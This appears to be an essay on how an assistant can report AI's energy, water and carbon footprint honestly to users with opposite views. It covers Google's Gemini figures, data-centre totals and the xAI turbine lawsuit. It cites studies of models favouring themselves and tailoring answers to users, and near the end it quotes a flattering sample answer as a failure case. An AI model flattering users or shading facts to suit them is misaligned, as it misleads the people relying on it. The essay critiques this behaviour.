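Google said its median prompt uses as much energy as nine seconds of television, and five drops of water. Two researchers whose work Google had cited, Shaolei Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao (cited as de Vries for the 3 Wh figure), objected. PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information* reports their main complaints.

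Google reports the energy use of the median Gemini prompt, which can be much lower than the average. Suppose nine prompts use 0.24 Wh each and a tenth needs a reasoning answer that uses 4.7 Wh. The median is 0.24 Wh, but the average is (9 × 0.24 + 4.7) / 10, or about 0.69 Wh. Google's researchers say they chose the median because a few very demanding prompts would make an average unrepresentative of ordinary use. The median is therefore a good answer when a user asks about a typical question. But multiplying it by the number of prompts doesn't give Google's total, and the company published neither the average nor the total for Gemini.

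Another complaint is about how Google counts carbon emissions. In 2024, the electricity for its data centres caused about 345 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh, based on the power grids they were connected to. Google counted 94 grams after subtracting the clean power it had paid for. For a 0.24 Wh prompt, that works out to about 0.08 grams before the subtraction and 0.02 grams after it. The higher figure is closer to what the local power plants emitted. An assistant that quotes either figure should say whether it subtracts Google's clean power purchases.

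The critics also pointed out that the study left out training, images and video. Joshi argues in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact* that companies like to talk about single prompts because the figure for each is tiny, while their total electricity use keeps rising. The writer Andy Masley defends the focus on single prompts. In *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, Masley complains that the title of a news article about Google's study would vaguely reinforce many people's impression that chatbots add a lot to their own water use. Both have a point, because Google's figure is good evidence about a typical text prompt in May 2025 but little help in judging whether the industry is growing too fast.

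### Five drops or a bottle of water?

Water figures vary even more than electricity figures. Privette's *AI and Water* separates the water that cools a data centre, the water used to generate its electricity, and the water used to make its hardware. Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres, or five drops, covers only the cooling.

Google said it left out the water used by power plants because it doesn't fully control how much they use. De Vries-Gao replied, according to VU Amsterdam, that the plants use this water because of the company's demand for electricity, and that companies already have to report the carbon emissions from electricity they buy. Google's study counts those emissions, so it seems inconsistent to leave out the water.

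Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that generating power for American data centres in 2023 consumed about 4.5 litres of water per kWh. At that rate, generating the power for a 0.24 Wh prompt consumes roughly 1.1 millilitres. Adding Google's figure for cooling water brings the total to about 1.3 millilitres, or 27 drops. That is five times Google's figure alone, but a half-litre bottle would still cover about 370 prompts.

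The claim that every prompt uses a bottle of water is out of date. *Making AI Less “Thirsty”* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) estimated that GPT-3, a model from 2020, used a half-litre bottle for every 10 to 50 medium-length answers. The Washington Post later popularised a much higher figure of about a bottle per prompt. In *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), Masley says that the researcher who supplied that figure no longer agrees with it, and that current models probably use about thirty times less.

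The French company Mistral reported in 2025 that one answer used 45 millilitres of water, based on a broader life-cycle analysis. *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (Mukherjee, 2026) was still covering the dispute over Google's figure in November 2026. An assistant should therefore say that a short answer probably uses between a few drops and a few spoonfuls of water, depending on what one counts.

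### Twenty questions and a day of agents

A number like 0.34 Wh means little to most people without a comparison. An average American household uses about 29,000 Wh of electricity a day. Twenty short answers use 20 × 0.34 = 6.8 Wh, or about 0.02% of that. The table gives the same comparison for other kinds of use.

| Use in one day | Electricity (Wh) | Share of a US household's day |
|---|---|---|
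| Twenty short answers | 6.8 | 0.02% |
| Twenty short answers at Epoch AI's 0.6 Wh | 12 | 0.04% |
| Twenty reasoning answers | 94 | 0.3% |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 0.5% |
| Hausfather's average day of coding agents | 3,000 | 10% |

The conclusion about short answers holds whichever estimate is right. Even at 0.99 Wh each, the top of Bahi's range, twenty short answers would come to only 0.07%. The figure for agents is much less certain, because Hausfather gives a range of about 4% to 20%.

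The same energy use can look large or small depending on the comparison. Hausfather's agents would use 10% of an American household's electricity, but their emissions would be about 2% of an average American's, since people also drive, fly, heat their homes and buy things. In Britain, where a typical household uses about 7,400 Wh a day, the same agents would use about 40% of a household's electricity. All of these percentages are correct, so an assistant should choose the comparison that fits the user's question and country, and shouldn't give the 2% to people who like AI and the 10% to people who don't.

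### Why small personal figures don't settle the total

Twenty questions use a trivial amount of electricity, but AI's total use is not trivial, and an assistant that mentions only the first fact could mislead people. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (trillion watt-hours) in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity. That includes AI and everything else they run, such as video streaming and email. Bahi cites one forecast that data centres will use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, with servers built for AI using 31% of it.

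Short chatbot answers account for very little of this. ABC News reports that people send ChatGPT about 2.5 billion requests a day. If each used 0.34 Wh, they would draw about 35 megawatts on average, compared with about 64,500 for all the world's data centres. Most of AI's electricity must therefore go to other things, such as training, video and longer tasks. Agents could add much more. By Bahi's calculation, if a billion people each gave a coding agent ten tasks a day, the agents would need nearly as much power as all of today's data centres.

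AI's total emissions are harder to estimate because companies don't report AI separately from their other computing, as de Vries-Gao's *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* explains. He put AI's emissions at 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to VU Amsterdam. For comparison, New York City emitted 52.2 million tonnes in 2023. AI's emissions are large for one technology, but they are only about 0.1% to 0.2% of the world's emissions from fossil fuels.

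People worry more about the growth in AI's energy use than about the present total. Ostrovsky reports that the power AI data centres need has roughly doubled every year. If that continued, American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, not far below the 120 gigawatts that all of American industry used on average in 2025. Chips and models have become much more efficient, but demand has grown faster.

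### What happens near a data centre

Residents can't work out how a new data centre will affect their town from their own share of AI's energy use or from the world total. Some worry about their electricity bills, and the evidence on this is mixed. Between 2020 and 2025, prices often rose less in states with many data centres, such as Virginia, than in the country as a whole. A large new customer can help pay for the existing grid, but it can also force the utility to build more, and other customers may have to pay for that.

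Wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. An independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to data centres, while some observers blamed faulty demand forecasts instead. An assistant should tell a worried resident that data centres' effect on bills depends on the region and that analysts disagree about what caused the recent increases.

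Air pollution is a clearer problem in some places. Elon Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines to power its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, and University of Tennessee researchers found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen lung disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods afterwards.

A lawsuit over a second site is still going on. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026) reports that the civil rights organisation sued in April over 27 turbines that power Colossus 2 from Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis. The NAACP says xAI needed air permits for them. Rozier's *NAACP sues xAI over data center turbines in Southaven* reports that Mississippi officials had told xAI it didn't, because the turbines were "temporary" and "mobile". But Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against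 xAI* notes that in January the federal Environmental Protection Agency said even portable turbines need permits. Mississippi issued a permit for the site in March, which the NAACP (2026) condemned.

Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that the federal government took xAI's side in June. On October 30, the court refused to dismiss the case. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* that the plant could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but that figure is not a measurement. An assistant can report the measured rise in Memphis as a finding. For Southaven, it should say that the court has let the case continue but hasn't decided whether xAI broke the law.

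### What the assistant's maker has to gain

A company that sells access to large AI models may not want to show people how much energy the models use, because it could lose business. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between a large language model and a smaller one. Only 4.7% picked the smaller model when they saw no energy information, compared with 39.3% when they saw an energy label. Those who picked it were less satisfied afterwards, perhaps because they had read that it was less powerful.

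Models may also favour their makers without anyone intending it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that models predicted less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked the same question about AI agents in general. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models strongly tend to favour things associated with themselves. Neither study covered energy use, so the findings justify testing for this bias but don't show that it affects answers on that topic.

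The companies also differ in how much they have disclosed. Google has published a detailed method, OpenAI one unexplained number, and Anthropic no energy figure per prompt. Joshi reports that when someone pressed Anthropic for more information, it pointed to one of Masley's posts arguing that chatbot use isn't bad for the environment. An assistant built on Claude should therefore tell users that its figures come from outside estimates, because Anthropic hasn't published any. If someone asks Grok about the turbines near Memphis, it should say that its maker is the company being sued.

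Along with any such disclosure, the assistant should give users a way to check the answer. It can also cite people whose conclusions go against their own sympathies. Joshi boycotts AI and encourages others to, but accepts that boycotting it to save grams of carbon won't achieve much. Hausfather uses coding agents every day, but concluded that they use hundreds of times as much energy as chat.

### One set of facts for two users

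Suppose a woman avoids AI on principle because of its environmental impact, but her employer now requires staff to use an assistant. She tells the assistant this and asks how much harm her twenty short questions a day are doing. A programmer tells the same assistant that he runs coding agents all day. He says people who complain about AI's energy use can't do arithmetic, because a prompt uses a third of a watt-hour, and he asks it to confirm that his use is negligible.

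A model might well give different users different facts about AI's energy use. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) asked 31 models questions from a German survey of environmental attitudes, and 19 gave greener answers than the average German. They tested three models further and found that the answers shifted when the prompt said that the user was, for example, a company's finance chief or worked for an environmental group. GPT-5.2's answers shifted least and Claude Sonnet 4.6's most. The survey measured attitudes, not knowledge of energy use, but a model that gives greener answers to an environmentalist could also choose more alarming figures for her.

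The two answers below are illustrations that nobody has tested on users. Both must contain the same bold sentences, which give the core facts, and the same italic sentence, which states the maker's interest. The rest may differ.

The answer to the woman could read:

> Twenty short questions a day add very little to your own energy use. A short chatbot answer uses about 0.3 watt-hours, and most estimates fall between about 0.2 and 1. A coding agent uses roughly 150 watt-hours per task, though that figure comes from one heavy user's records. An average American household uses about 29,000 watt-hours a day, so twenty short answers would be about 0.02% of that, and a heavy day of coding agents about 10%. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, for AI and everything else, and AI's use is growing fast. In Memphis, air pollution rose near one AI data centre after its owner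 installed gas turbines. The company that makes me benefits when people use AI more, so you may want to check these figures in TokWatt, a public database that lists its sources. Ketan Joshi, a critic who boycotts AI, also says that avoiding it won't save one person much carbon. You may have other reasons to avoid it, such as not wanting to support the industry, and you can't judge those reasons from these figures.

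The answer to the programmer could read:

> You're right about ordinary chat, but a prompt to a coding agent probably uses hundreds of times as much energy. **A short chatbot answer uses about 0.3 watt-hours of electricity, and most estimates fall between about 0.2 and 1. A coding agent's task uses roughly 150 watt-hours, though that figure comes from one heavy user's records. An average American household uses about 29,000 watt-hours a day. Twenty short answers would be about 0.02% of that, and a heavy day of coding agents about 10%. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, for AI and everything else, and AI's use is growing fast. In Memphis, air pollution rose near one AI data centre after its owner installed gas turbines.** *The company that makes me benefits when people use AI more, so you may want to check these figures in TokWatt, a public database that lists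 its sources.* Your own total could be much higher or lower. If your tool logs how many tokens it processes, I can help you estimate it.

The opening sentences differ because the users asked about different things. The woman learns that her own use is small, and the programmer learns that his isn't like ordinary chat. Her answer also includes the less convenient facts about agents and the industry's total, because without them she might take her 0.02% as proof that AI's energy use doesn't matter. The programmer was right that ordinary chat uses little energy, and he might think the assistant was scolding him if it left that out.

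The assistant doesn't tell either of them what to do. Once the programmer knows the figure, he can decide whether a tenth of a household's electricity is negligible, which depends partly on what his work is worth. If the woman replies that she will still avoid AI whenever she can, she hasn't made a factual mistake that the assistant should correct.

The shared part is longer than many users would want. A developer could shorten it, but would have to cut the same sentences from both answers. Otherwise the assistant might drop the Memphis pollution for the programmer and the 0.02% for the woman, and each would get an answer that suited them.

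### Three bad answers to the programmer

A flattering answer might read:

> You're right, and you've clearly looked at the numbers more carefully than most critics. The median Gemini prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours, less energy than watching nine seconds of television. Google cut that figure 33-fold in one year.

Both claims about Gemini are true, but they describe a chatbot, and the programmer asked about coding agents. At 0.24 Wh each, Hausfather's 1,138 prompts would have used about 0.3 kWh, but he estimated that they used 170 kWh. The programmer would come away with a sourced figure that is probably hundreds of times too low.

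A preachy answer might read:

> A day of coding agents can use a tenth of a household's electricity. Families near data centres are breathing polluted air so that programmers can type less. You could consider whether your convenience is worth that, and write your own code when you can.

The first sentence is accurate. But the assistant doesn't know which data centre runs his agents, and it blames him for pollution he may have nothing to do with. It also never admits that he was right about chat. He asked for a fact and got a judgement of his character, which gives him reason to think the assistant is against him and to doubt the one useful number in the answer.

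An empty answer might read:

> Estimates of AI's environmental impact vary widely depending on the methods used, and experts disagree. You may want to check several sources.

Estimates vary, but mostly for reasons the assistant could have explained in a sentence. The user had even told it which kind of task he meant. After this answer, he would probably keep assuming that every prompt uses a third of a watt-hour, since nothing in it suggests that agents and chat differ in energy use.
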